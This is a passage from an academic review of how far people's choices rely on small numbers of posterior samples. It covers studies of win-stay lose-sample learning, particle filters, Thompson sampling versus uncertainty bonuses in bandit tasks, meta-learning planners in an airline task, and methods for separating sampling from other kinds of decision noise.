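Independent sampling, in which a learner draws a new sample from the posterior after every observation, produces the same group averages as win-stay, lose-sample, so only the sequence of each person's answers can distinguish the two rules. In one of the experiments, red blocks activated a machine five times out of six, green blocks three times and blue blocks once. Participants had to guess the color of a block that had lost its cover, before and after each of four demonstrations. If all three colors are equally likely at first and the block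 activates the machine, a learner who had guessed red will switch to another color 7% of the time under win-stay, lose-sample and 44% of the time under independent sampling.

Bonawitz and colleagues began with a simpler task, in which 36 children aged four and five and 60 adults guessed which colored blocks would light up when they touched each other. One demonstration then ruled out 12 of the 16 possible rules. Of the 20 adults whose first guess was consistent with the demonstration, three changed their answer, while independent sampling predicts that about 12 would. Two of the 15 such children changed theirs, compared with a prediction of about six. Strict win-stay, lose-sample predicts no changes here, because every remaining rule predicted the demonstration with certainty.

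For the task with the uncovered block, the table gives the log-likelihood of the answers under each rule. Higher (less negative) is better.

| Group | Participants | Win-stay, lose-sample | Independent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 60 | −215 | −251 |
| Children, same experimenter throughout | 40 | −217 | −197 |
| Children, new experimenter after each answer | 40 | −172 | −200 |

The adults' answers clearly fit win-stay, lose-sample better than independent sampling. The children's answers fit independent sampling better when one experimenter kept asking the same question, possibly because they took the repetition as a hint that their answer was wrong. When each question came from someone who had not heard the previous answer, the children switched less and win-stay, lose-sample fit better. The models fit the children's answers poorly, however. Random guessing among three colors would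 score −220 over the five answers that each of the 40 children gave, or −176 over the four that followed a demonstration.

The comparison shows that successive answers depend on each other, but this could have other explanations. Someone who knew the whole posterior but preferred to repeat earlier answers would also switch less than independent sampling predicts. Bonawitz and colleagues did not fit a model of such a person, or of a learner with an intermediate number of particles, which they left for future work.

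A win-stay, lose-sample learner holds one hypothesis at a time but must still remember earlier evidence, because it draws from the full posterior whenever that hypothesis fails. In another experiment, 20 adults saw a block activate the machine eight times, fail twice and then activate it twice more. Over 90% still called it red after the failures. The group's answers had a correlation of 0.91 with the Bayesian posterior, which win-stay, lose-sample matches in aggregate, and 0.05 with a version of the rule that resampled using only the last two observations. These adults may have acted on one sample, but they also used their memory of earlier observations.

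### A hundred particles for detecting change

The largest estimates of D come from a task in which the correct answer keeps changing. *Inference in Dynamic Environments* (Steyvers and Brown, 2008) describes an experiment, published the following year, in which 103 undergraduates watched cans of tomatoes drop from four hidden pipes. After each can, they had to say which pipe had produced it. The cans scattered around each pipe with a standard deviation of half the distance between pipes, so a can closer to a neighboring pipe could mean either that the active pipe had changed or that the can had scattered. The active pipe changed with a probability of 8%, 16% or 32% per can, depending on the condition.

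In Steyvers and Brown's particle filter, each particle is a guess about which pipe is active, and the agent answers with the most common guess. They fitted the number of particles to each person by maximum likelihood, and the estimates ranged from 12 to 400, with a mean of 110. Since the model's accuracy hardly improves beyond about 250 particles, many participants behaved as if they were using nearly the whole posterior. In the model, much of the participants' error comes from a wrong belief about how often the pipe changed. On average, they acted as if the three rates of change were 11%, 15% and 17%.

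There were only four hypotheses, so 110 particles carry almost the same information as four probabilities, and a person who updated those probabilities directly would behave in nearly the same way. The result therefore does not mean that people kept 110 separate samples in mind. With so few hypotheses, exact updating may be easy enough that sampling saves little.

Steyvers and Brown did not report fits of rival models, though one simple rival would have been informative. Given the scatter of the cans, someone who ignored the past and always named the nearest pipe would be right about 76% of the time in the long run (68% for the two inner pipes and 84% for the outer ones). The participants averaged about 70%, so their accuracy alone is not evidence of sophisticated inference. The case for many particles therefore depends on how well the model predicts which answers they gave.

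### Bandits whose success rates change

In a restless bandit problem, the success rates change over time, so an agent has to keep checking options it has already tried. *Modeling Human Performance in Restless Bandits with Particle Filters* (Yi, Steyvers and Lee, 2009) reports two experiments with four options and analyzes 40 games of 50 choices for each person. In the first experiment, with 27 participants, all four success rates had a 20% chance of being replaced on each trial. In the second, with 36 participants, the rates drifted gradually.

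Yi and colleagues compared two particle filters in the first experiment. The first used its particles to guess when the rates had last changed, then planned exactly for the period until the next change. Even with one particle, it earned about as much as the best participants, so it could not describe those who earned less. In the second, each particle was a guess about the current success rates, and the agent chose the option that most particles ranked highest. With different numbers of particles and expected rates of change, this simpler filter reproduced most of the combinations of reward and switching seen in participants.

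With one particle, the simpler filter behaves somewhat like a learner who repeats a choice after a success and switches after a failure. Suppose its particle gives the chosen option a success rate of 0.9, and the agent correctly expects the rates to change on 20% of trials. The algorithm's update rule implies that the agent has a 56% chance of replacing all its guesses after a failure and a 12% chance after a success. Adding particles makes these changes less erratic and raises the reward, but the benefit levels off at 100 to 200 particles.

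The results do not give a best number of particles for people, because Yi and colleagues found that the model's behavior varied too much from run to run to estimate one reliably for each participant. Showing that a flexible model can produce most people's average reward and switching rate is also a much weaker test than predicting their individual choices. In the first experiment, win-stay, lose-shift, a rule that uses no posterior, earned nearly as much reward as the particle filters. It repeats an option that has just produced a reward and otherwise picks another at random. In the second experiment, many participants switched about as often as this rule would.

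### Thompson sampling or an uncertainty bonus?

Other bandit studies examine how uncertainty affects exploration. Thompson sampling explores because its draws vary more when the agent knows less. The main alternative, upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each option a bonus proportional to the agent's uncertainty about it. Gershman (2018), in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*, separated the two by looking at how choices change with different kinds of uncertainty.

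Suppose the agent's beliefs about the average rewards of two options are normal, with means Q₁ and Q₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. A Thompson sampler draws one value for each option. The difference between the draws has mean V = Q₁ − Q₂ and standard deviation TU = √(σ₁² + σ₂²), the total uncertainty, so the agent chooses option 1 with probability

$$P(1) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{V}{TU}\right)$$

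where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If V = 2 and both standard deviations are 1, the agent picks the better-looking option 92% of the time. If both are 3, it does so only 68% of the time. When the two means are equal, it is indifferent, even if it knows much more about one option than the other. An agent with an uncertainty bonus would instead prefer the option it knows less about.

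Gershman's model combines both effects. As *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* sets it out,

$$P(1) = \Phi\!\left(w_1 V + w_2\,RU + w_3\,\frac{V}{TU}\right)$$

where RU = σ₁ − σ₂ is the relative uncertainty. A positive w₂ represents a bonus and w₃ the effect of random sampling, while w₁ gives ordinary choice noise that does not depend on uncertainty. Exact one-draw Thompson sampling corresponds to w₁ = w₂ = 0 and w₃ = 1. An agent that averages D draws for each option divides the variance of the difference by D, so for this agent w₃ = √D. In the example with standard deviations of 3, averaging four draws would raise the probability of picking the better-looking option from 68% to 83%.

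Gershman ran one experiment with a fixed and a variable option and another with two variable options. People's choices showed both effects, and the hybrid model described them better than either strategy alone. The later brain-imaging study, with 31 participants, used the same model and found separate neural correlates of relative and total uncertainty. *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration* (Fan, Gershman and Phelps, 2023) again found a mixture in a much larger sample of 985 people across two studies. Their choices reflected directed exploration (the bonus), random exploration that depends on uncertainty, and a random component that does not.

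Some evidence favors Thompson sampling more directly. Speekenbrink and Konstantinidis (2015), in *Uncertainty and Exploration in a Restless Bandit Problem*, compared several models of choices among options whose average rewards changed over time. They found that a substantial number of participants chose each option according to the probability that it was the best, as a Thompson sampler does. But with more than two options, Thompson sampling is harder to distinguish from an uncertainty bonus. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* points out that it then no longer always favors the option with the highest estimated mean. Suppose two options each have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while a third has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 10. A Thompson sampler picks the third option 46% of the time and each of the others 27% of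 the time, so it appears to seek uncertainty even though it gives no bonus for it.

People also respond to how many choices remain, which plain Thompson sampling ignores. In the Horizon Task, participants see a few outcomes from two options and then make either one free choice or six. According to *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration*, when six choices remained, participants were more likely to try the less familiar option on their first free choice, and their choices were more variable. An agent that averaged fewer draws when more choices remained could reproduce the extra variability, but not the stronger preference for the less familiar option.

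### Rivals to sampling, including recent tests

Adding simple heuristics to Thompson sampling can improve its fit to people's choices. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* describes a model that adds a bonus for options the person has never tried and occasional uniformly random choices (epsilon-greedy noise). *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours* (2026) reports that a model of this kind had won an earlier comparison with UCB and hybrid models because it best predicted held-out choices. The winning model used one posterior draw per option, but it also needed the novelty bonus and the random choices.

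In *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, people chose among four options. The best model updated its beliefs by Bayesian methods, then chose using an uncertainty bonus and a tendency to repeat the previous choice, without drawing from the posterior. This tendency, called perseveration, makes sticky behavior harder to interpret, because it can make an agent with the full posterior look as if it were holding on to a single hypothesis.

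*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025) compared agents that seek novelty, information or surprise with one that has no such motive. The study fitted each model to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. Seeking novelty was by far the most probable explanation for most participants' behavior, and seeking information came second. An agent can count how often it has seen something without maintaining a posterior, so this result suggests an alternative to sampling that takes less computation.

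Ferguson and Fyshe (2025), in *Modelling human exploration with light-weight meta reinforcement learning algorithms*, tested another rule that does not use a posterior. Their algorithm, IDBD, learns by trial and error how strongly to react to new outcomes. In three tasks, it matched human choices better than two common baselines: a Q-learning model that does not represent uncertainty, and a Kalman filter, which tracks the mean and uncertainty of each option's reward. Ferguson and Fyshe caution that they used a moderate number of participants and did not test every model in the literature.

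*Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* (2026) found that when people chose which of two tables to explore, the difference in uncertainty between the tables predicted their choices better than expected information gain or previous exposure did. The study proposes that people sometimes avoid uncertainty because choosing what to explore can itself demand too much memory and time. This resource-rational explanation concerns which options people explore and doesn't address how many hypotheses they sample.

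These three comparisons weaken the case for sampling by showing that other rules can predict exploration well. None of them included an agent with an adjustable D, so they did not test whether one draw would fit better than five.

### Samples from the world and samples from a belief

Other research also finds that people rely on small samples, but here the samples are observations. *Decisions from experience* (Hertwig and Pleskac, 2010) discusses experiments in which people choose between two gambles without being told the payoffs. Clicking on a gamble shows one outcome drawn at random. People can click as often as they like for free, then make one choice for real money. They typically stop after about seven draws from each gamble.

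Hertwig and Pleskac simulated choices in 1,000 random pairs of gambles, always picking the gamble with the higher sample average. This rule chooses the gamble with the higher expected value about 60% of the time after one draw from each, 78% after five, and 81% after seven. Going from 10 draws to 20 adds only two percentage points. As with Vul and colleagues' majority vote, most of the benefit comes from the first few samples.

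Hertwig and Pleskac suggest another reason for stopping early, which is that small samples tend to exaggerate differences. Suppose one gamble pays $32 with a probability of 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and the other always pays $3. Their expected values differ by only $0.20. But in seven draws from the first gamble, a person has a 48% chance of never seeing the $32, in which case the averages differ by $3. Over all possible samples of seven, the expected size of the difference is about $3.07. The choice therefore feels easier than it should, although the gamble that looks better is not always the better one.

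This small sample also leads people to give rare outcomes too little weight. In half of the trials in one study that Hertwig and Pleskac cite, participants never saw the rare outcome. Fox and Hadar showed that prospect theory, a standard account of choices between described gambles, can also explain these choices if we replace the true probabilities with the frequencies people saw. We therefore don't need to assume that people drew only a few samples from their beliefs.

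Internal samples, which are draws from a belief, cannot make up for a lack of external samples, which are observations of the world. Suppose someone with a uniform prior has seen five successes in seven pulls of a lever. Their posterior for its success rate is Beta(6, 3), with a standard deviation of 0.15. If they estimate the rate with one internal draw, their typical error is 0.21. A hundred draws reduce the error to about 0.15, but more draws cannot reduce it below the posterior's standard deviation. Someone who has seen 50 successes in 70 pulls has a typical error of 0.075 with one internal draw, about half the first person's error with the full posterior.

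In a bandit experiment, the participant's choices determine the external samples, which the experimenter can record, but any internal samples are hidden. How long a person explores isn't enough to determine D, because someone who stops after seven observations may have used the whole posterior at every step. To estimate D, researchers therefore have to give the model the same outcomes the person saw and measure how much of the remaining variation in choices comes from sampling the resulting belief.

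## How can a planner use D draws to carry knowledge from one problem to the next?

In most of the models so far, an agent samples hypotheses about how good its current options are. In the airline task used above to illustrate exact planning, Khosravi and colleagues have the agent sample candidate priors instead. Their few-sample agent keeps an exact record of each airline's flights on the current route, but it bases its prior for each new route on D draws from the hyper-posterior, the distribution over candidate priors that it has learned from earlier routes. D therefore limits how well the agent carries experience from one route to the next.

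### Different routes, same airlines

The task has ten routes with ten flights each, and the same three airlines (Ascend, Summit and DynaAir) serve every route. As in the first section, airline k's on-time rate on route m comes from that airline's own Beta distribution, which is the same on every route:

$$\theta_{mk} \sim \text{Beta}(a_k, b_k)$$

Because each route has its own draw, the best airline on one route may not be the best on the next.

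Khosravi and colleagues used four versions of this environment. The airlines' mean on-time rates were either 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 or 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the variance of each airline's rate across routes was either 0.02 or 0.04. A traveller needs fewer flights to find the best airline on a route when the means are far apart. Low variance makes earlier routes more useful for predicting the next one.

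Each candidate on the planner's list specifies a Beta prior for every airline. In the main analysis, each airline's mean could be 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.8, which gives 5³ = 125 candidates for three airlines.

### Updating the hyper-posterior

Let w_m(j) be the weight on candidate j before route m, and let a_jk and b_jk be the Beta parameters it gives airline k. Suppose airline k has s_k on-time flights and f_k delays on the route. Under candidate j, the probability of these results is

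$$L_m(j) = \prod_k \frac{B(a_{jk}+s_k,\; b_{jk}+f_k)}{B(a_{jk},\, b_{jk})}, \qquad B(a,b)=\frac{\Gamma(a)\,\Gamma(b)}{\Gamma(a+b)}$$

This is the Beta-Binomial marginal likelihood. It averages over every on-time rate the airline might have on this route, so the planner never has to estimate the rate itself. (We can omit the number of possible orderings of the flights, because it is the same for every candidate.) Bayes' rule then gives the weights for the next route:

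$$w_{m+1}(j) = \frac{w_m(j)\,L_m(j)}{\sum_i w_m(i)\,L_m(i)}$$

We can do the calculation by hand, multiplying the predicted probabilities flight by flight. In the two-airline example from the first section, candidate 1 gives Ascend a Beta(3, 1) prior and Summit a Beta(2, 1) prior, and candidate 2 swaps these priors. After three on-time flights with Ascend on the first route, the weights on candidates 1 and 2 were 5/9 and 4/9. Suppose that on the second route the traveller takes one late flight with Summit and two on-time flights with Ascend.

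- Under candidate 1, the probability is 1/3 × (3/4 × 4/5) = 0.200.
- Under candidate 2, it is 1/4 × (2/3 × 3/4) = 0.125.

The odds for candidate 1 rise from 5:4 to (5 × 0.200):(4 × 0.125), or 2:1. The traveller therefore starts the third route with weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

### Three planners with one recursion

Khosravi and colleagues compare three planners, which all use the Bellman recursion within a route. They can be written with the same equations. Let w(j) be the weight a planner gives candidate j during a route. Its estimate of airline k's on-time rate, given the results on this route so far, is

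$$\bar\mu_k = \sum_j w(j)\,\frac{a_{jk}+s_k}{a_{jk}+b_{jk}+s_k+f_k}$$

This estimate takes the place of the posterior mean in the recursion from the first section, which gives each airline a value Q(k). The value of a state now allows for epsilon-greedy choice noise on later flights:

$$V = (1-\varepsilon)\max_k Q(k) + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\sum_k Q(k)$$

Khosravi and colleagues calculate a separate value under each candidate and then average the values, but the result is the same because all candidates share the same V. The planners differ only in their candidates and weights:

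| Planner | Candidates | Weights during route m |
|---|---|---|
| DP (dynamic programming) | Only Beta(1, 1) for every airline | 1 |
| MetaDP | The full list | w(j) = w_m(j) |
| BRMDP(D) (boundedly rational meta dynamic programming) | The full list | w(j) = n_j / D |

DP treats every route as new and transfers nothing. MetaDP uses the whole hyper-posterior. BRMDP(D) works as follows:

1. At the start of the route, draw D candidates from the hyper-posterior, with replacement, and let n_j be the number of times candidate j comes up.
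2. Give each candidate the weight n_j/D, and keep these weights for the whole route.
3. Solve the recursion backward from the last flight, then fly the route.
4. Update the full hyper-posterior with the route's results, and make D new draws for the next route.

The agent keeps its full hyper-posterior between routes, so, unlike a particle filter, it can later draw a candidate it missed this time. With D = 1, it plans as if the candidate it drew were certainly true. As D goes to infinity, the shares n_j/D approach the hyper-posterior weights and BRMDP(D) becomes MetaDP. The shares converge slowly. For a candidate with a weight of 2/3, the standard deviation of its share is 0.47 with one draw, 0.15 with ten and 0.05 with a hundred.

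Suppose the third route in the example has only one flight. DP rates the two airlines equally. MetaDP estimates an on-time rate of 0.722 for Ascend and 0.694 for Summit, so it chooses Ascend. BRMDP(1) chooses Ascend when it draws candidate 1, which happens two thirds of the time, and Summit otherwise. BRMDP(3) follows the majority of its draws and chooses Ascend 74% of the time. Planning with one draw reduces the expected on-time rate only from 0.722 to 0.713, because the two airlines' estimated rates are so close.

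On longer routes, the agent can partly recover from a bad draw. Suppose candidate 1 is true but the agent has drawn candidate 2. On a route with one flight, it loses 0.083 on-time flights compared with an agent that knows the true prior. On a route with two flights, it loses only 0.100 in total, because it switches to Ascend if Summit is late.

*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) gives a general bound on the loss from using a wrong prior. For Thompson sampling over H choices, the bound is of order H²ε, ignoring logarithms, where ε is the total-variation distance between the priors, the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two priors. The paper extends its analysis to a wider family of Bayesian algorithms. In the ten-flight example, the distance between the two candidate priors is at least 0.148, so the bound,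 ignoring constants, is at least 14.8 flights, which is more than the route has. The bound is informative only when the priors are much closer together.

### Drawing a prior in machine learning

*Meta-Thompson Sampling* (Kveton, Konobeev and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed drawing one prior per problem. Its algorithm, MetaTS, keeps a distribution over possible priors, draws one at the start of each problem, runs Thompson sampling with it, and updates the distribution when the problem ends. For options that succeed or fail, it uses a finite list of Beta priors, as Khosravi and colleagues do.

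BRMDP's new features compared with MetaTS are the planning within each route and the adjustable number of draws. Khosravi and colleagues list the closed-form update as one of two new features, but Kveton and colleagues give the same formula for this case. MetaTS draws a prior once per task and success rates before every choice, whereas BRMDP(1) draws only the prior. Without choice noise, BRMDP(1)'s choices on a route follow from that draw and the flight outcomes, apart from ties. It also takes account of the number of flights left, which MetaTS ignores.

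In one simulation, Kveton and colleagues used two options and two candidate priors with equal starting weights. Candidate 1 gave the options Beta(6, 2) and Beta(2, 6) priors, and candidate 2 reversed them. Each run had 20 tasks of 200 choices. After a few tasks, MetaTS lost reward at nearly the same rate as a Thompson sampler that knew the true prior, and it did better than one that started every task with uniform priors.

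Their theoretical guarantee is for options with normally distributed rewards. Over M tasks of T choices with K options, the regret bound has one term for Thompson sampling with the true prior, which grows in proportion to M, and another for learning the prior, which is of order

$$K\,T^2\sqrt{M}$$

The second term grows more slowly than M, so the loss per task from not knowing the prior shrinks toward zero. One draw per task is therefore enough in the long run. But with three options and ten tasks of ten choices each, this term is about 950 before constants, and there are only 100 choices in total, so this result does not show that one draw is enough in a task as short as the airline experiment.

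Later algorithms use the distribution over priors without drawing from it. *Modified Meta-Thompson Sampling for Linear Bandits and Its Bayes Regret Analysis* (2024) uses the most probable candidate prior for each task. *No Regrets for Learning the Prior in Bandits* (2021) averages the candidates into one prior that reflects the remaining uncertainty, then runs Thompson sampling with it. MetaDP is similar, but it leaves out part of the Bayes' rule update that this algorithm makes to the averaged prior after each outcome within a task.

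### How far is MetaDP from the optimum?

Khosravi and colleagues treat MetaDP as the rational benchmark, the policy of a consumer who can integrate exactly over the hyper-posterior at every decision. The following analysis of their equations, which is not in their paper, shows that MetaDP differs from the exact Bayesian optimum in two ways.

The first is that MetaDP keeps w_m(j) fixed until the route ends, although every flight is evidence about the candidates. The correct weights during the route are

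$$w(j \mid \text{results so far}) \;\propto\; w_m(j)\,L(j)$$

where L(j) is the marginal likelihood of the results so far on this route. Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2021), in *Thompson Sampling with a Mixture Prior*, update the weights in this way after every observation. Their algorithm draws a candidate from the updated weights before each choice, then draws success rates from that candidate's posterior.

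Fixed weights can change what the planner does. Suppose two flights remain on a new route and the planner knows that DynaAir is on time 55% of the time. For Ascend and Summit, the planner uses the two candidates from the MetaTS simulation, with equal weights.

| | MetaDP | Exact updating |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for Ascend after it is on time once | 0.556 | 0.667 |
| Estimate for Summit after Ascend is late once | 0.500 | 0.625 |
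| Value of starting with Ascend | 1.053 | 1.146 |
| Value of starting with DynaAir | 1.100 | 1.100 |

A delay on Ascend makes candidate 2 more likely, and so Summit looks better. MetaDP does not account for this, so it undervalues trying Ascend and chooses DynaAir twice. Fixing this would not require a larger table, because the correct weights depend only on the starting weights and the counts that MetaDP already tracks.

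Fixed weights can also make MetaDP's predictions inconsistent. Suppose an airline's prior is Beta(1, 1) under one candidate and Beta(8, 2) under another, with equal weights. MetaDP assigns a probability of 0.167 to an on-time flight followed by a delay, but 0.186 to a delay followed by an on-time flight. Exact updating gives 0.156 for both orders. BRMDP(1) does not have this problem because it has only one candidate, and so no weights to update. It plans optimally for the route under the prior it has drawn, although that prior may be wrong.

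The second departure is that MetaDP places no value on information that would help only on later routes. Suppose two routes have one flight each, and DynaAir is again on time 55% of the time. Summit's prior is either Beta(9, 1) or Beta(1, 9), with equal weights, so its expected on-time rate is 0.5. MetaDP chooses DynaAir on the first route, learns nothing about Summit, and chooses DynaAir again, for an expected total of 1.100 on-time flights.

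An exact planner for the whole task tries Summit first. If Summit is on time, Summit's expected on-time rate on the next route rises to 0.82. Otherwise, the planner switches to DynaAir. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.185. MetaDP would never try Summit, even with a hundred such routes.

BRMDP(1) achieves an expected 1.114 on-time flights over the two routes, more than MetaDP. Half the time, it draws the favorable prior for Summit, tries Summit on the first route, and can use what it learns on the second. BRMDP(1) differs from MetaDP here as a Thompson sampler differs from an agent that always takes the option with the highest posterior mean, except that BRMDP(1) keeps each draw for a whole route.

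This example exaggerates the problem, because MetaDP explores only to improve later flights on the same route, and here each route has one flight. With ten flights per route, it does explore, and what it learns also helps on later routes. In Khosravi and colleagues' simulations without choice noise, MetaDP improved sharply at the start of later routes, while BRMDP(1) improved more gradually.

An exact planner for the whole task would be far harder to compute than MetaDP. Its best action on a route depends on the results of all earlier routes, and each completed route has 3,003 possible sets of counts. Before the tenth route, there are more than 10²⁵ possible records of the nine earlier routes, even ignoring their order.

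### What the chosen candidates imply

The candidates in the main analysis have a further property that simplifies all the planners. For an airline with mean μ, Khosravi and colleagues set the prior to Beta(μ, 1−μ), so its two parameters always sum to one. If μ_jk is the mean that candidate j gives airline k, the estimate above becomes

$$\bar\mu_k = \frac{\sum_j w(j)\,\mu_{jk} + s_k}{1+s_k+f_k}$$

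The weights now affect MetaDP's plans only through the average prior mean for each airline, so MetaDP plans exactly as DP would if it started the route with a single Beta prior for each airline, centered on that average. MetaDP's predictions no longer depend on the order of the flights, but they still differ from those of exact updating because the weights stay fixed. The difference is modest after one flight. If all 125 candidates start with equal weights, one on-time flight raises an airline's estimate from 0.50 to 0.75 under MetaDP and to 0.79 under exact updating.

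The spread of these priors is a larger problem. Beta(0.8, 0.2) has a variance of 0.08, compared with 0.02 or 0.04 in the experiment, so the list contains the true means but not the true priors. When the true variance is 0.02, an airline with a mean of 0.8 has the prior Beta(5.6, 1.4). If a planner has learned the three means 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the best airline is late on its first flight, the estimate for that airline falls to 0.70 under the true prior but to 0.40 under MetaDP, below the 0.50 MetaDP gives the middle airline.

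The wide priors also slow learning across routes. If an airline is on time for all ten flights on a route, the odds of a mean of 0.8 over a mean of 0.5 rise by a factor of about 3 under these priors, but would rise by a factor of about 27 under priors with the true variance of 0.02.

BRMDP(D) uses the same wide priors as MetaDP and learns across routes in the same way. So in the main analysis, MetaDP and BRMDP(1) differ only in the prior means they use on each route. MetaDP averages these means over the hyper-posterior, while BRMDP(1) takes them from a single draw. If BRMDP(1) fits people's choices better, that is evidence against the averaged means, but it does not rule out exact Bayesian planning with more accurate priors.

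## Can few-sample choice be told apart from other kinds of noise?

A few-sample agent makes variable choices, but so does an agent that computes the whole posterior and then makes errors when choosing, or one that makes errors while updating its beliefs. A few-sample model may therefore fit choices such as those in the airline experiment better than an exact planner does simply because it allows for more randomness. To find out whether people sample, researchers need situations in which sampling and the other kinds of noise predict different behavior, and a single choice between two options does not provide this.

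### Five accounts of variable choices

Let π(x) be the posterior probability of answer x. An agent with this posterior could give different answers on different occasions for at least five reasons.

- **Fresh draws.** For each choice, the agent draws D answers from π and takes a majority vote or, if the answer is a number, their average.
- **Posterior exponentiation.** The agent draws once, but from the posterior raised to a power L, so that

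$$P(x) = \frac{\pi(x)^L}{\sum_y \pi(y)^L}$$

  With L = 1 this is an ordinary draw, and as L grows the agent settles on the most probable answer. For two options, L is the exponent that Vul and colleagues used to compare studies of probability matching.
- **Softmax.** The agent values every option exactly and then chooses with probability proportional to exp(Q(x)/τ).
- **Inference noise.** The agent makes a random error each time it updates its beliefs. Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses, and observation i adds ℓ_i to the log odds of the first. The exact log odds after n observations are Λ = ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_n. If each update also adds a normal error with standard deviation s, the agent favors the first hypothesis with probability

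$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Lambda}{s\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

- **Autocorrelated samples.** The agent draws from π, but each draw resembles the one before. In the simplest version, draws that are g steps apart have a correlation of ρ^g.

### Where the accounts coincide

A one-draw agent matches probabilities, so if the better of two answers has a posterior probability of 0.7, the agent gives that answer 70% of the time. Exponentiation with L = 1 gives the same figure by definition. So does a softmax with a temperature of 1 if the agent values each answer by the logarithm of its posterior probability, because exp(log π) = π. Adding one random error to the exact log odds also gives 70% if the error follows a standard logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal one. Autocorrelation doesn't affect a single draw considered on its own.

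Varying the posterior probability helps separate some of these accounts. A softmax over the probability of being right, rather than its logarithm, matches one draw when the better answer has a probability of 0.7 and the softmax temperature is 0.47. At the same temperature, when the better answer has a probability of 0.9, the softmax chooses it 84% of the time, compared with 90% for one draw.

Other pairs of models make similar predictions. When the better answer has a posterior probability of 0.7, a vote among three draws picks it 78.4% of the time, as does exponentiation with L = 1.52. At a probability of 0.9, the two predict 97.2% and 96.6%, and a researcher would need about 5,000 choices to expect odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct model. For a numerical answer with a normal posterior, the average of D draws has variance σ²/D, and the posterior raised to the power L has variance σ²/L.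 The two models therefore predict the same distribution of answers when L = D, and even unlimited data could not distinguish them.

The table shows three situations in which the accounts can differ. It assumes that only a correct answer earns a reward, though an agent that averages its draws would average them under any reward rule.

| Account | Posterior with two peaks | Same posterior reached through more observations | Same question again, no new evidence |
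|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws, averaged | Some answers between the peaks | Equally variable | Independent answers |
| Fresh draws, majority vote | Answers at the peaks | Equally variable | Independent answers |
| Posterior exponentiation | Answers at the peaks | Equally variable | Independent answers |
| Softmax | Answers at the peaks | Equally variable | Independent answers |
| Inference noise | Answers at the peaks | More variable | Same answer, because the error is stored in the belief |
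| Autocorrelated samples | Depends on how the agent combines them | Equally variable | Similar answers |

### Posteriors with two peaks

Suppose someone has left a phone either at home, with probability 0.7, or at the office, with probability 0.3. If they draw two locations and average them, 42% of the time they will look halfway between the two, even though they know the phone is not there. Under exponentiation with L = 2, they go home 84% of the time and to the office 16%. With a majority vote among three draws, they also go to one place or the other.

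*On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* (Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert, 2014) used this difference to test the accounts. On each trial, 24 participants saw a line of 100 dots, one of which was a hidden target, and a cue to the target's position, with some random error. They moved a cursor to their best guess and succeeded if the cursor covered the target. The arrangement of the dots displayed the prior, so participants did not have to learn or remember it. After training with Gaussian priors, each participant continued with Gaussian priors, other single-peaked priors, or priors that mostly had two peaks.

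Acerbi and colleagues first compared 24 models, which combined three decision rules with optional noise in reading the cue, noise in judging the prior, and occasional lapses. The best model used posterior exponentiation, a noisy estimate of the prior, and lapses. The models were compared on a scale that penalizes complexity, where a difference of 10 counts as strong evidence. Models with exact decisions did worse by 173 on average, and models with a single ordinary draw by 422, so in this task one draw described people less well than no decision noise. The exponent was between 1.8 and 14 for most participants, with a median of 6.4, and above 20 for five very precise ones.

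A second comparison, limited to trials with clearly non-normal posteriors, added an agent that averages its draws. The estimated share of the population was 64% for exponentiation with lapses and 10% for averaging. The models were hard to separate for several participants when the priors had a single peak, but the result was clear when they had two.

This rules out averaging for most participants, but it does not show that they drew from an exponentiated posterior. Acerbi and colleagues use the power function as a convenient approximation. They simulated one agent with a full posterior plus random noise and another that built a rough posterior from a few draws. Both agents applied the task's actual scoring rule by choosing the position most likely to cover the target, and their answers followed almost the same power function. Both therefore remain possible explanations of the participants'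 answers.

Sanborn and Beierholm (2016), in *Fast and Accurate Learning When Making Discrete Numerical Estimates*, reached a similar result with priors that people had to learn. They asked participants how many dots had flashed on a screen, with most of the correct answers near one of two values. They measured perceptual noise in a separate task, where participants judged which of two screens had more dots, so that they had fewer unknowns to fit in the main task.

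The answers clustered around both values, which rules out an agent that always reports the posterior mean. Many answers also fell between the two values, which an agent that reports the most probable number would rarely produce. Across three experiments, participants' behavior was intermediate between drawing once from the posterior and choosing its maximum. The in-between answers are weaker evidence for averaging than in the phone example, because those numbers were sometimes correct and a single draw could also produce them.

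### Noise that builds up with the evidence

Acerbi and colleagues gave participants one prior and one cue on every trial, so the researchers could not tell whether the noise entered while participants combined the two or when they chose. In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) varied the number of observations to separate these stages. Participants saw 2 to 16 tilted patterns, called cards, at about three per second, and then judged which of two or three decks the cards came from. Each deck favored a different tilt, but the tilts overlapped a great deal between decks.

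The variability of people's choices, measured against the exact Bayesian answer in units of log-likelihood, grew almost in proportion to the number of cards. Noise that entered only at the final choice would not depend on the number of cards. Errors in perceiving each card would also accumulate, but in the model they could explain the results only if people's threshold for telling tilts apart was 19 degrees with two decks and 23 degrees with three, although the patterns were the same.

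A second experiment measured this threshold directly. On half the trials, a tone signaled participants to classify only the last card. Their threshold was 2.4 degrees, well below the 21 degrees needed to explain their judgments of whole sequences by perceptual error alone. When Drugowitsch and colleagues fitted all three sources together for the two-deck task, inference noise accounted for 89% of the variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second. The review *Noise in Cognition* classes inference noise as computational noise, which arises in the mental operations between perception and response.

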